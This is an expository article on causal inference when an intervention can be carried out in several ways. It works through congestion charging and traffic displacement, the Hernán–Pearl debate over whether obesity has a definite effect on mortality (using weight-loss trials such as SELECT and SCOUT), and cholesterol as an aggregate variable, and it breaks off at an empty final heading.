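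Prajapati (2026), in *Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes*, estimates a much larger fall in traffic, 42%, by comparing streets in the zone with streets north of it. Displacement onto the northern streets would inflate this estimate, but if traffic on the zone's streets fell by about 7%, as driving in the zone as a whole did, traffic on the northern streets would have had to rise by about 60% to explain it. No other study found a rise close to that, so the estimate probably has other problems too. Prajapati also found 25% more traffic on bridges over the East River and suggests that drivers were changing routes to avoid the charge. But drivers are unlikely to avoid it by taking bridges that lead into the zone, and the MTA found that fewer vehicles entered overall.

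The choice of comparison area can matter for shops as well as roads. In *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities* (2026), a comparison with other parts of New York suggests that the charge reduced visits to Manhattan by 6.5%, but it assumes that the charge did not affect those other parts. An analysis that allows for such effects by grouping places according to people's movements finds no significant change in visits.

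Evidence is mixed on whether air pollution fell inside the zone, but there is little sign that it moved elsewhere. Warren (2026), in *Congestion pricing hasn’t changed much about NYC’s air quality, city report finds*, describes a city health department study that found no increase in pollution near major highways outside the zone. Environmental assessments had predicted dirtier air there, including along the Cross Bronx Expressway, as lorries avoided Manhattan. Columbia Climate School's *Study Links NYC Congestion Pricing Policy to Cleaner Air In Lower Manhattan* (2026) reports that fine-particle pollution inside the zone was about 13% lower than expected from weather and regional trends. Cook and colleagues found little effect. A 13% fall seems large for a 7% fall in driving, given that traffic is only one source of fine particles.

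In other cities, the effect on surrounding traffic depended on the road. Cook and colleagues cite Herzog, who found that London's charge reduced traffic on free roads leading into the centre, and Gibson and Carnovale, who found that Milan's charge increased traffic on roads that drivers could use to avoid the centre. Roads that feed the charged area lose traffic when fewer people drive there, but some drivers may switch to roads that bypass the area.

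### Driving bans, road closures and new public transport

Since 1989, Mexico City has used a ban instead of a charge. Most cars must stay off the road one weekday a week, and the last digit of the number plate determines which day. A household can get around the ban by buying a second car that is banned on a different day, and can then use both cars on days when neither is banned.

In a 2008 study, the economist Lucas Davis compared air pollution readings from across the city before and after the ban began. He found no evidence that the air had improved, but he did find that the number of cars had grown and that more of them were high-emission vehicles. A count of banned cars on any one weekday would have missed the extra cars, because their plates allowed them to drive that day. In a 2013 study of carbon monoxide levels, Gallego, Montero and Salas found that the ban worked at first but lost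 its effect as households bought more cars. A causal graph should therefore have an arrow from the ban to car ownership as well as to driving on the banned day. A bus line that removed the same number of cars on the first day would give people no reason to buy a second car.

Closing a road can reduce traffic in the area as well as divert it. A 2002 review by Cairns, Atkins and Goodwin covered about 70 cases in which towns had closed roads or taken space away from cars. In half of the cases, at least 11% of the vehicles that had used the affected road or area could not be found on the surrounding roads afterwards. Some drivers had presumably changed how, when or whether they travelled. But the counts covered only the affected roads and those nearby, so some of the missing cars may have been on roads further away.

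London's low-traffic neighbourhoods use barriers or cameras to keep through traffic off residential streets. Asa Thomas and Rachel Aldred collected councils' traffic counts for 46 of these schemes. Traffic fell substantially on the streets inside the schemes and changed little on average on the boundary roads. That average can hide increases on some boundary roads, where residents gain nothing from decreases on others. The counts cover only the streets inside the schemes and the boundary roads, so they cannot show whether people in London drove less overall.

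Public transport may relieve a particular road without reducing driving across the city. In a 2011 study of metropolitan areas in the United States, the economists Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner found that driving on interstate highways grew in proportion to the length of their lanes, so 10% more lane length led to about 10% more driving. They found no evidence that adding buses changed total driving. The likely explanation is that when some drivers switch to the bus, the roads become faster and other people start to drive. *Evaluating Impacts of Traffic Regulations in Complex Mobility Systems Using Scenario-Based Simulations* (Burzacchi and Pistore, 2026) describes this extra driving, called induced traffic, as a general risk of policies that improve the supply of transport.

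The two-road model leaves this out by assuming that nobody starts driving when the trip gets shorter. Suppose instead that people keep joining the roads until the trip again takes 22 minutes. The north road then returns to 1,200 cars and the south road to 800, even though 400 former drivers now take the bus, so more people are travelling in total. This problem affects a charge less, because the people who might fill the empty space have to pay it too.

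This weakens Janzing and Garrido Mejia's example without refuting it. Unlike a speed limit, additional buses don't push cars onto the other road, but they may not keep cars off the first road for long. Duranton and Turner's result concerns whole metropolitan areas over decades, so a new line could still reduce traffic on a road beside it.

### Would a larger graph be enough?

One might object that how traffic on the north road is reduced seems to matter only because the graph has too few variables. A model that includes only the north road and the town's total emissions cannot predict a side effect such as extra cars on the south road. On this view, adding the south road, the buses and the number of drivers would solve the problem.

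This does solve part of the problem. In the larger model, displacement is an ordinary downstream effect because the speed limit raises t, which affects both N and S. The model gives the right traffic on both roads for a speed limit, more buses or a combination of the two. With a 2-minute delay and 200 people switching to the bus, for example, it predicts 1,000 cars on the north road and 800 on the south road. do(N = 1,000) predicts the same, but only because the speed limit adds as many cars to the south road as the buses remove.

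Even with the larger model, the researcher cannot predict what will happen if the north road loses 200 cars without choosing the means, that is, whether to change t, D or both. Adding more roads to the graph would not remove the need for this choice, because a speed limit and a bus line would still enter it at different points. Once the researcher knows t and D, however, knowing the traffic on the north road does not improve the forecast for the south road.

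It is also hard to know when the graph is large enough. For Mexico City it must include car ownership, and for a new bus line it must include the people who do not yet drive but would if the roads were faster. The size needed also depends on the outcome, so a graph large enough to predict traffic may be too small to predict household budgets or shop sales. For example, a charge on both roads and a free bus could each persuade the same 400 people to stop driving, with identical effects on traffic. But the charge takes money from everyone who still drives, and some of the people who stop driving because of it may stay at home instead of going to the shops.

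Burzacchi and Pistore's computer simulation of a proposed traffic charge in Bologna is an example of a larger model. The user specifies details of the charge, such as the price, the hours and who is exempt, and how drivers might respond, such as whether they keep or change their habits. The user can then compare different versions of the charge before the city introduces any of them. But Burzacchi and Pistore assume the causal relationships instead of estimating them from data. If drivers respond in a way that the model does not include, such as buying a second car, adding more streets to the model will not correct the forecast.

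## Body weight: the same loss by diet, surgery or drugs

Nobody can set a person's weight directly. A doctor can recommend a diet, prescribe a drug or refer the patient for surgery, and each can affect health in ways unrelated to weight. Since 2008, epidemiologists have argued about what this means for the question of how much obesity shortens life.

Most studies of whether obesity shortens life use the body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. A person who is 1.75 metres tall and weighs 92 kg has a BMI of 30, the usual threshold for obesity. Researchers record many people's BMI, follow them for years and compare the death rates of heavier and lighter people, after adjusting for differences such as age and smoking. In *Does obesity shorten life?* (2008), the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued that the result has no clear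 causal meaning, because the researchers do not say how the heavier people would have become lighter.

### Hernán and Taubman's argument

*Paper 1* (Jones, 2024) summarises a thought experiment in which a ruler who wants to prevent deaths from obesity orders three randomised trials. One tests exercise, another tests a diet, and the third tests both together. In every trial, the treated group ends up with a lower BMI and fewer deaths than a control group that lives as usual, but the reduction in deaths differs between trials. The ruler can choose the programme that saves the most lives. However, each trial measures the effect of a particular programme, so none of them measures "the effect of obesity".

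Researchers who compare heavier and lighter people in the general population report a single effect of obesity, though it would be strange if they could answer a question that three experiments could not. According to Hernán and Taubman, they get a single number only by making a hidden assumption. They may be assuming that every way of changing BMI has the same effect on mortality, which is unlikely. Or they may be imagining an impossible intervention that gives heavier people the mixture of diets, habits and other influences on weight that lighter people have now.

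In *Causal Inference: What If*, Hernán and Robins (2024) imagine that a man called Zeus gains 20 kg between the ages of 35 and 40 because somebody makes him exercise less. He dies of a heart attack at 49. In a parallel universe, he gains the same 20 kg because somebody makes him eat more, and he has no fatal heart attack before 50. The potential outcome "Zeus after gaining 20 kg" therefore has two values, but consistency requires one. Hernán and Taubman, quoted in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, object that the outcome under "a BMI of 20" is "too vague a concept" because nobody knows how each participant came to have that BMI.

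This vagueness also weakens two other conditions that researchers need when they cannot run an experiment. The first is **exchangeability**, which means that the groups being compared would have had the same average outcome if they had received the same treatment. Randomisation makes this true on average. Without it, researchers try to achieve exchangeability by adjusting for everything that affects both the treatment and the outcome, but these factors differ between treatments. People who exercise may have more free time and healthier joints than others. People who eat less may be dieting, or they may have lost their appetite because of an undiagnosed cancer. A researcher who has not specified how people lose weight does not know which of these differences to adjust for.

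**Positivity** means that every kind of person in the study has some chance of receiving each treatment. If surgeons give a new heart to every patient in critical condition, for example, there are no untreated critical patients for comparison. A researcher might adjust for every possible influence on weight, including diet, exercise, illness and family history. But among people who are alike in all these respects, few may differ much in weight. Adjusting for more influences therefore makes exchangeability more plausible but positivity less plausible.

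When a study doesn't specify how weight is lost, it can also be hard to notice that the intervention it implies is absurd. Hernán and Robins point out that comparing obese and non-obese people at age 40 corresponds to a trial that makes the obese group thin overnight, perhaps by "a massive liposuction". Almost nobody in the data has lost weight that suddenly. Hernán and Robins suggest asking instead what would happen if people lost 5% of their BMI each year from the age of 40 until it fell to 25. This still doesn't specify a method, but people could lose weight at that rate.

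The argument does not apply to every effect of obesity. If the outcome is whether an employer invites an applicant to an interview after seeing a photograph, Hernán and Robins accept that how the applicant became obese may not matter, since the employer responds only to what the photograph shows. They also accept that a study of running need not specify whether people run clockwise or anticlockwise around the park, because experts agree that the direction makes no difference to health. The method matters when it has its own effects on the outcome, and researchers can investigate whether it does.

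### Five studies of weight loss

Five studies provide evidence on whether the health effects of losing weight depend on the method. Look AHEAD tested diet and exercise, SELECT tested the drug semaglutide, and SCOUT tested an older drug, sibutramine. The Swedish Obese Subjects study followed people who had weight-loss surgery. Samuel Klein and colleagues examined women before and after liposuction, in which a surgeon sucks fat from under the skin. In the table, "cardiovascular events" means mainly heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease or stroke, though the definition varies between studies.

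| Study | Participants | Weight loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look AHEAD | 5,145 people with type 2 diabetes | 8.6%, against 0.7% in the control group, after one year; 6.0% against 3.5% at the end | No clear change in cardiovascular events |
| SELECT | 17,604 people with cardiovascular disease but no diabetes | 10.2%, against 1.5%, after four years | 20% lower risk of cardiovascular events |
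| Swedish Obese Subjects | 4,047 people with severe obesity | 14% to 25% after ten years, depending on the operation | 24% lower risk of death |
| Klein and colleagues | 15 women with obesity | 9 to 10 kg of fat | No clear change in risk factors for heart disease |
| SCOUT | 9,804 people with cardiovascular disease, diabetes or both | 2.6 kg before randomisation, then a further 1.7 kg on the drug | 16% higher risk of cardiovascular events |

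**Diet and exercise.** *Meal Replacements for Weight-Related Complications in Type 2 Diabetes* describes Look AHEAD, a trial in which researchers at 16 US centres randomly assigned people to an intensive programme or to ordinary diabetes education. The programme aimed for more than 7% weight loss through fewer calories and more physical activity. According to the *2025 Brazilian evidence-based guideline on the management of obesity*, participants had an average BMI of 36, and the researchers stopped the trial after a median of 9.6 years because it was very unlikely to show a benefit. By then, 403 people in the programme and 418 in the control group had had a cardiovascular event. The estimated risk was 5% lower with the programme, but the margin of error ran from 17% lower to 9% higher.

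A benefit may have been hidden because the weight difference between the groups shrank from about 8 percentage points to 2.5, and because the control group took more drugs for cholesterol and blood pressure. The programme may also have helped some people and harmed others. *Association of Lifestyle Intervention With Risk for Cardiovascular Events*, a later reanalysis, links the programme to lower risk among people whose blood sugar was well controlled at the start, and to higher risk among those with very high blood sugar.

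Participants who lost at least 10% of their weight in the first year had a 21% lower risk than those whose weight stayed the same or rose. But the researchers had not assigned anyone to lose 10%, and those who did may have been healthier or more determined. *Type 2 Diabetes Incidence and Mortality* includes a survey finding that shows how misleading such comparisons can be. People with diabetes who had tried to lose weight and failed were about a quarter less likely to die during the follow-up. Lower weight cannot explain this, but their efforts may have improved their health in other ways, or they may have taken better care of themselves in general.

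Even a clear benefit in Look AHEAD would not have shown that weight loss was responsible. As *Intentional Weight Loss and Longevity in Overweight Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* points out, a better diet and more exercise can each protect the heart whether or not a person loses weight.

**Semaglutide.** SELECT compared weekly injections of semaglutide with a placebo in people aged 45 or over with a BMI of at least 27. Cardiovascular events occurred in 6.5% of the semaglutide group and 8.0% of the placebo group over an average of about 40 months. Primary Care Notebook, the source of the weight losses in the table, also reports that waists shrank by 7.7 cm on semaglutide and 1.3 cm on placebo.

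Deanfield, Lincoff and colleagues (2025), in *Semaglutide and cardiovascular outcomes by baseline and changes in adiposity measurements*, estimated how much of semaglutide's cardiovascular benefit came from losing fat. When they adjusted for changes in waist size, the reduction in risk fell from 20% to 14%. They concluded that smaller waists accounted for about a third of the benefit and that the benefit did not depend on how much weight people lost. Novo Nordisk, which makes semaglutide, funded the research.

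A third is probably too precise a figure, and it may be too low. Waist size is an imperfect measure of the fat around the organs, so adjusting for it removes only part of that fat's effect. The researchers also acknowledge that some people in the placebo group may have lost weight because they were ill, which would make weight loss look less beneficial than it is (Patient Care Online, 2025). An earlier analysis also suggests that weight could play a larger role. The estimated reduction in risk was 33% among people who had lost at least 5% of their weight by week 20, and 15% among those who had lost less or gained weight (Patient Care Online, 2024). The researchers described these results as comparable because the margins of error overlapped, but overlapping margins do not show that the reductions were equal.

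The Swedish Obese Subjects study compared 2,010 people who had weight-loss surgery with 2,037 similar people who received ordinary care. After an average of about 11 years, 5.0% of the surgery group and 6.3% of the control group had died. As Flanders and Augestad note in a commentary on obesity research, patients chose whether to have the operation. The groups may therefore have differed from the start.

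The operation is also only part of a surgical patient's treatment. Katsoulis (2024), in *Bariatric Surgery and Cardiovascular Disease*, criticises studies that treat surgery as a single event and overlook the preparation for it, which may also affect heart disease. For instance, a patient who has to stop smoking before an operation would benefit from stopping even without the operation. Surgery can also change the hormones that the gut releases, and the review *Obesity in adults* (Lingvay, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes benefits of surgery beyond weight loss.

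**Liposuction.** Klein and colleagues (2004) removed far more fat from 15 women than cosmetic liposuction usually does, then tested them again 10 to 12 weeks later. The women's insulin sensitivity, blood pressure, cholesterol and signs of inflammation had not clearly improved. These measures usually improve in people who lose a similar amount of fat by dieting. Liposuction removes fat from under the skin but leaves the fat around the organs, and Examine's *A weight-neutral approach to obesity* mentions evidence that abdominal fat may increase afterwards. The study was too small and short to measure effects on heart attacks or deaths, but it shows that a person can lose a good deal of fat without the usual benefits.

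**Sibutramine.** Sibutramine suppresses appetite but can also raise blood pressure and pulse rate. In the SCOUT trial, everyone took the drug for six weeks and was then randomly assigned to continue or switch to a placebo. Those who continued lost more weight, but 11.4% of them had a cardiovascular event, compared with 10.0% of the placebo group. The manufacturer withdrew the drug in 2010.

These studies differ in more than how people lost weight. Surgery patients were heavier to begin with and lost two or three times as much weight as the people in Look AHEAD. Everyone in Look AHEAD had diabetes, and nobody in SELECT did. The difference between the results of those two trials could also be due to chance. If semaglutide and the lifestyle programme had the same effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about 6% of the time.

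SCOUT is harder to explain by weight loss alone. People on sibutramine lost a little weight, which should have helped them slightly, but they had more heart attacks and strokes than people on placebo. Weight loss alone could explain both drug trials only if it harmed people in SCOUT and helped people in SELECT. A side effect of sibutramine is a simpler explanation for the harm in SCOUT.

A better test would randomly assign similar people to several methods that produce the same weight loss. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* quotes Yanovski and colleagues as arguing that if several methods with different mechanisms improved health by similar amounts, this would be good evidence that the weight loss itself was responsible. The five studies don't form such an experiment, but the harm from sibutramine and the lack of benefit from liposuction support Hernán and Taubman's premise.

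### What a study estimates when methods are mixed

A study of BMI in the general population includes people who reached their weight in all these ways and many others. In *Causal Inference Under Multiple Versions of Treatment* (2013), Tyler VanderWeele and Hernán showed that an estimate from such data averages over a mix of versions, as with the hilly and flat cycle rides. They identified the exact mix and the conditions under which the average has a causal meaning.

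Suppose half of a population is younger and half is older, and people lose 10 kg by either exercise or diet. The table gives invented figures for each group's risk of dying within ten years. The last column shows how the people in the data who lost weight did it.

| Age group | No weight loss | Loss by exercise | Loss by diet | Methods in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 6% | 3% | 5% | 75% exercise, 25% diet |
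| Older | 20% | 12% | 18% | 25% exercise, 75% diet |

Among people who lost weight, the average risk is 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 5 = 3.5% for younger people and 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 18 = 16.5% for older people. A researcher who adjusts for age counts the two age groups equally, since each is half the population, and gets an average of 10%. Without weight loss the average is 13%, so the researcher reports that losing 10 kg lowers the risk by 3 percentage points.

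In symbols, let L = 1 mean that a person lost weight, a the age group, k the method, and Y(k) the outcome if the person loses weight by method k. The average of 10% is then:

Σₐ P(a) · Σₖ P(k | L = 1, a) · E[Y(k) | a]

This is what would happen if everybody lost 10 kg by a method drawn at random, with the odds for their age group. It is a real causal effect, but hardly anyone would want to carry out such a policy. The table compares it with policies that somebody might choose.

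| Policy | Average risk | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Draw the method by lot, with the odds for one's age group | 10.0% | 3.0 points |
| Everyone exercises | 7.5% | 5.5 points |
| Everyone diets | 11.5% | 1.5 points |
| Half of each age group exercises and half diets | 9.5% | 3.5 points |

A health ministry that expected a diet programme to lower the risk by 3 points would see a reduction of only 1.5 points. Under the last policy, people use each method equally often overall, as they do in the data if equal numbers of younger and older people lost weight. The policy saves more lives because more of the older people exercise, and they benefit most from exercise. The result therefore depends on who uses each method as well as on how many people use it.

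Hernán and Robins describe the same problem in randomised trials. Two hospitals each run a trial of an operation under the same protocol, with similar patients and surgeons. One sends its high-risk patients to the experienced surgeons, and almost nobody dies. The other assigns surgeons without regard to risk, and many patients die. Randomisation guarantees a fair comparison within each trial, but the results differ because the protocol does not specify how to assign surgeons to patients.

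To separate the methods, researchers need to record which one each person used and anything that affects both the choice of method and the outcome, which in the example is age. If equal numbers of younger and older people lost weight, the risk is 5.25% among all those who exercised and 14.75% among all those who dieted. This difference of 9.5 points is more than twice the true difference of 4 points, because most of the dieters are older. Age does not affect who loses weight, so researchers who list only the causes of losing weight would leave it out.

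A person's BMI is often the result of decades of eating, exercise, work and illness, which few studies record in detail. Researchers can still estimate an average effect over this unknown mix, but Goetghebeur and colleagues note that the estimate's causal interpretation then holds only in settings with the same mix. A new drug changes the mix, so an estimate from the years before semaglutide may be a poor guide to what happens when millions of people take it.

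### Pearl's reply

Pearl accepts that diet and exercise can have different effects on mortality, but denies that this makes the effect of obesity undefined. In a 2018 paper that borrows Hernán and Taubman's title, *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, he argues that do(obesity = x) describes a change in body fat alone, as if it occurred naturally while diet, exercise and everything else stayed the same. He attributes any other effect of a diet or drug on the heart to the diet or drug, not to obesity.

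A small model shows how this works. Let W be a person's excess weight in kilograms, E their weekly hours of exercise, D their extra food, measured so that one unit adds a kilogram, and R their risk of dying within ten years, in per cent. The figures are again invented:

W = 20 + D − 2E

R = 10 + 0.1W − 0.5E

A person with D = 0 and E = 0 has 20 kg of excess weight and a risk of 12%. There are several ways to remove 10 kg:

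- **Exercise:** five hours a week lower the risk by 1 point through weight and by 2.5 points directly, which makes 3.5.
- **Diet:** ten fewer units of food lower the risk by 1 point, all of it through weight.
- **A drug with a side effect:** if it also adds 1.5 points by raising blood pressure, the risk rises by 0.5.
- **do(W = 10):** the risk falls by 1 point.

The four changes have three different effects on risk, but weight contributes the same amount in each, 0.1 points per kilogram. Pearl argues that scientists mean this contribution when they refer to the effect of obesity. Researchers can also use the same model to calculate the effect of a particular method, provided that the model includes everything the method changes.

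This is also why Pearl regards consistency as a theorem. A person who already exercises for five hours has W = 10 and R = 8.5. Replacing the equation for W with the constant 10 leaves this person's R at 8.5. The same holds in any structural causal model, because setting a variable to the value it already has leaves every other value unchanged. In Pearl's terms, Zeus exercises less in one universe and eats more in the other, and these differences affect his heart by routes other than weight, so his two fates do not show that one weight has two outcomes. Pearl thinks Hernán and Taubman have confused the condition "if Zeus had weighed 20 kg more" with the actions that could make it true.

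The theorem is correct, but we still have to specify what else would change if a person's weight were different. Hernán and Robins accept that consistency always holds in one well-known philosophical theory, which defines "what would have happened" by the possible world most like the actual one, but they argue that it is then unclear which world is most like ours when a person's weight is different. A structural model resolves this by listing what stays fixed, so the result depends on whether that list and the equations are correct.

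Pearl defends his approach with the example of gas pressure. The pressure of a gas depends on its volume, its temperature and the amount of gas, and nobody can change the pressure without changing at least one of them. Yet drivers can sensibly discuss how tyre pressure affects the bumpiness of a ride without saying whether they pumped in more air or the tyre warmed up in the sun. Doctors likewise discuss the effects of blood pressure, although it too can change in many ways. Pearl says that if an effect were undefined whenever it depended on how the cause was changed, blood pressure would have no well-defined effect on any organ.

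The tyre example works because warming a tyre or pumping it up affects the ride mainly through pressure, a single physical quantity to which the tyre responds. BMI is less like pressure, since the effect of losing a kilogram may depend on whether it was muscle, fat under the skin or fat around the organs. Pearl concedes that BMI is a coarse stand-in for obesity, which would ideally be described by several bodily measurements. This concession matters because published estimates of deaths from obesity mostly rely on BMI.

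Pearl's other main example is smoking. Researchers cannot make people stop smoking, but they can vary cigarette advertising and use the results to estimate what smoking does to the lungs. He argues that this effect is worth knowing because it is a stable biological fact, whereas people's responses to advertising differ between cultures.

Knowing the effect of obesity could also guide research. In a 2015 blog post, Pearl imagines finding that one unit of obesity shortens life by 20 years. This would justify a major search for ways to lose weight, even if the first ones had side effects. If one unit shortened life by only about a month, the search would waste money. According to *Educational note*, a paper on types of causes, medical research often begins with epidemiologists identifying a state such as high blood pressure as a cause of disease. Others then study the mechanism, and treatments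 follow. This is a good reason to study states as well as treatments, though SCOUT shows why a drug that changes the state still needs its own trial.

### Cartwright's objection and Hernán's answer

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright had raised a related objection in *Hunting Causes and Using Them* (2007). People who evaluate a policy want to know what would happen if somebody carried it out. A real policy may change many variables at once, including some that nobody foresaw, whereas do(x) changes one. Pearl replies that his methods can also predict the effects of an action that changes several variables, if the model describes the action.

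His reply covers only the changes that people foresee, because nobody can put unforeseen ones in the model. Even foreseeing a side effect may not be enough. Doctors already knew that sibutramine could raise blood pressure, but they needed a trial of almost 10,000 people to find out whether the harm outweighed the benefit of losing weight.

Hernán had answered the structural view in *Does water kill?* (2016), two years before Pearl's paper. The title's question has no useful answer until somebody specifies the water, the amount and the alternative. Clean water keeps people alive, but drinking far too much water can kill them, and so can drinking water contaminated with cholera. Hernán recommends refining a causal question until experts agree that no important vagueness remains. Because different ways of changing a variable often have different effects, he doubts that structural equations for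 variables such as obesity are always scientifically meaningful. On his web page, he gives the effect of obesity on mortality as an example of what is not a good scientific question.

His textbook with Robins considers the objection that it is still worth knowing how many deaths could be prevented if obese people "somehow" lost weight. They answer that "somehow" hides the problems with exchangeability, positivity and impossible interventions described above. Where researchers cannot specify an intervention, he and Robins suggest treating obesity as a predictor of death and leaving open whether it is a cause. A predictor of lung cancer may be a cause, like smoking, or may not be, like carrying a cigarette lighter.

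VanderWeele has since proposed a position between the two. In an appendix to a 2018 letter on well-defined hypothetical interventions, he suggests that "setting X to x" can be well defined without naming a method, as long as each person would have a single outcome, or a single distribution of outcomes, if X = x. Pearl welcomes this definition but disagrees with VanderWeele about whether a change that could never happen by itself meets it. VanderWeele notes that for a town's temperature to be different, its wind, its air pressure and the temperature of nearby towns might have to be different too. Pearl would hold all of these fixed and change only the temperature.

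Pearl agrees that real interventions have side effects and that the effects of particular diets or drugs are worth estimating. Hernán and Robins agree that a well-defined intervention need not be feasible, since scientists could discuss the effects of genetic variants before anyone could edit a gene. They also accept that no question is perfectly precise, and that researchers studying blood pressure may reasonably assume that the choice of drug does not matter. They rely on what experts know about each variable to judge whether its effects are well defined, while Pearl thinks the effects are well defined whenever the model contains an equation showing what responds to the variable.

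In practice, the two views require much of the same data. Suppose a researcher wants to estimate Pearl's figure of 0.1 points per kilogram but has no record of exercise. Among people with D = 0, those who do no exercise have 20 kg of excess weight and a risk of 12%, while those who exercise for five hours have 10 kg and a risk of 8.5%. Comparing them suggests 0.35 points per kilogram, more than three times the true figure, because the difference in risk includes the direct benefit of exercise. The researcher has to compare people who exercise equally but differ in weight, and needs enough of them. These requirements are Hernán and Taubman's conditions of exchangeability and positivity, and they apply whether or not the effect of weight is well defined.

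The choice between the views matters more for how researchers present their results. Hernán and Taubman object to statements such as "obesity causes 100,000 deaths a year" made without specifying an action that would prevent those deaths. Pearl could accept the statement as an estimate of the effect of an ideal change in body fat, if the researchers had measured obesity well and adjusted for diet, exercise and illness. But even on his view, a health ministry could not use the figure to forecast how many lives a diet programme or a new drug would save.

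## Cholesterol: one total, several ways to lower it

BMI combines muscle, fat under the skin and fat around the organs in one number, and few studies measure them separately. Total cholesterol is an aggregate variable, meaning it is computed from several others. It raises the same problem in a simpler form, because a routine blood test measures its main parts.

Cholesterol is a fatty substance that travels through the blood inside particles. Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) particles carry it to the body's tissues and can leave some of it in the walls of arteries. High-density lipoprotein (HDL) particles carry it back to the liver. People with more LDL cholesterol tend to have more heart disease, and people with more HDL cholesterol tend to have less. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL cholesterol, HDL cholesterol and a smaller amount in other particles, which the examples below ignore.

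### Ambiguous manipulations

The philosophers Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines used cholesterol as their example in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004). Nobody can change total cholesterol without changing LDL, HDL or both, so an instruction to lower the total by one point can be carried out in several ways. They call this an ambiguous manipulation. Someone carrying it out may never notice the ambiguity, because choosing a particular diet or drug determines how much LDL and HDL each change.

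Suppose that a person's risk of heart disease, in invented units, is 2 × LDL − 1 × HDL. The table shows five actions.

| Action | LDL | HDL | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower LDL only | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Lower HDL only | 0 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Lower both equally | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Lower LDL and raise HDL | −2 | +1 | −1 | −5 |
| Replace LDL with HDL | −1 | +1 | 0 | −3 |

The first four actions lower the total by the same amount, but one raises the risk and the other three reduce it by very different amounts. If a share p of the fall comes from LDL, the risk changes by 1 − 3p, so it stays the same when p is one third. The last action lowers the risk by 3 without changing the total.

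Graph surgery does not help here. In the causal graph, LDL and HDL each have an arrow to the total and an arrow to the risk, and the total has no arrow to anything. Applying do(total = x) deletes the arrows into the total and leaves LDL and HDL unchanged, so the risk does not change, just as it would not change if someone altered the number on the laboratory report.

The ambiguity can also make sound studies contradict each other. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) describe earlier experiments that used diets to raise or lower patients' total cholesterol. Some found that higher total cholesterol increased heart disease, and others found that it reduced heart disease. Both results could be correct if some diets mainly changed LDL and others mainly changed HDL.

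Observational studies can disagree for a similar reason. Suppose that LDL and HDL vary independently in two towns, and that in both towns each point of LDL raises risk by 2 and each point of HDL lowers it by 1. In the first town, LDL has a variance of 4 and HDL a variance of 1. Among people there whose totals differ by one point, LDL accounts for 0.8 of the difference on average and HDL for 0.2. Their risk therefore differs by an average of 2 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4, and a higher total looks harmful. In the second town the variances are swapped, so the average difference in risk is 2 × 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.4, and a higher total looks protective.

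Spirtes and Scheines asked what researchers can still learn from data if any measured variable might be a sum like this. Algorithms that search data for a causal graph usually assume that setting a variable to a value is one definite action. Without this assumption, some conclusions about the effects of actions remain reliable, but a careful algorithm has to return "can't tell" more often.

Data sometimes show that total cholesterol leaves out something relevant to heart disease. Suppose a diet lowers LDL by one point, raises HDL by one point and has no other effect on the heart. Among people with the same total, those on the diet will have less LDL, more HDL and a lower risk than the others. If food affected heart disease only through total cholesterol, both groups would have the same risk. The total may hide two parts with different effects, or the diet may affect the heart by a separate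 route such as blood pressure, but the difference in risk alone cannot show which.

*On the Recoverability of Causal Relations from Bulk Gene Expression Data* (2026) examines a related problem in biology, where laboratories often measure a gene's total activity across many cells. If two variables are related only through a third, this pattern also holds for the sums in linear systems but generally not in nonlinear ones. The pattern fails for total cholesterol even though every equation in the example is linear, because LDL and HDL have different coefficients.

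### When an average has a definite effect

Huang (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Scale*, proves a general condition for when it makes sense to speak of the effect of changing an average. Huang's subject is statistics for geographical areas, such as the average air pollution in a district. Let Xᵢ be the pollution in place i, Yᵢ an outcome there, such as the rate of asthma, and wᵢ the weight of the place, such as its population. Each place has its own linear equation, and no place affects another:

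Yᵢ = αᵢ + βᵢXᵢ + Uᵢ

An action changes pollution in the places by amounts s₁, s₂ and so on. The change in average pollution is enough to determine the change in average asthma if there is a single number b for which

Σᵢ wᵢβᵢsᵢ = b · Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ

holds for every change that the available actions can produce. The number b is then the effect of the average. (The theorem assumes that people can combine the available changes and scale them up or down.)

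If two actions lower average pollution equally, they can differ only by a reshuffle, which moves pollution between places without changing the average. The two actions have the same effect on average asthma if and only if the reshuffle doesn't change average asthma.

If any mix of changes is possible, then any reshuffle is possible too, so the effect is well defined only if all the βᵢ are equal. If every action must change all places by the same amount, no reshuffle is possible, so the effect is always well defined and equals the weighted mean of the βᵢ.

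Huang's example has two places of equal weight, with β₁ = 2 and β₂ = 0. There are three ways to lower the average of X by 1:

| Action | Change in the average of Y |
|---|---|
| Lower X by 1 in both places | −1 |
| Lower X by 2 in the second place only | 0 |
| Lower X by 2 in the first place only | −2 |

The effect of lowering the average has no single value if any action is allowed, but it is 1, the mean of 2 and 0, if only equal changes are allowed.

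LDL has an effect of 2 and HDL has an effect of −1. Replacing LDL with HDL is a reshuffle that changes the risk by 3, so total cholesterol has no definite effect when doctors can change the parts in any mix. If they could only change both parts equally, the effect of the total would be the mean of the two effects, or 0.5 per point, as in the table of five actions.

Total cholesterol has a well-defined effect if every available drug changes LDL and HDL in the same ratio, whether or not the changes are equal, as long as the total changes. If every drug lowered LDL by four points for each point it lowered HDL, the effect of the total would be (4 × 2 − 1 × 1)/5 = 1.4 per point. If a drug with a different ratio became available, the effect would no longer be well defined. Whether total cholesterol has a well-defined effect therefore depends on what doctors can prescribe. For some aggregates, the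 available actions even determine which of two variables is the cause.

The theorem covers only linear effects, and Huang leaves nonlinear ones aside. When effects are nonlinear, how an intervention is carried out can matter even if every part follows the same equation. For example, if pollution causes asthma only above a certain level, cleaning the air prevents asthma only in neighbourhoods where pollution exceeds that level.

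### When a simplified model agrees with a detailed one

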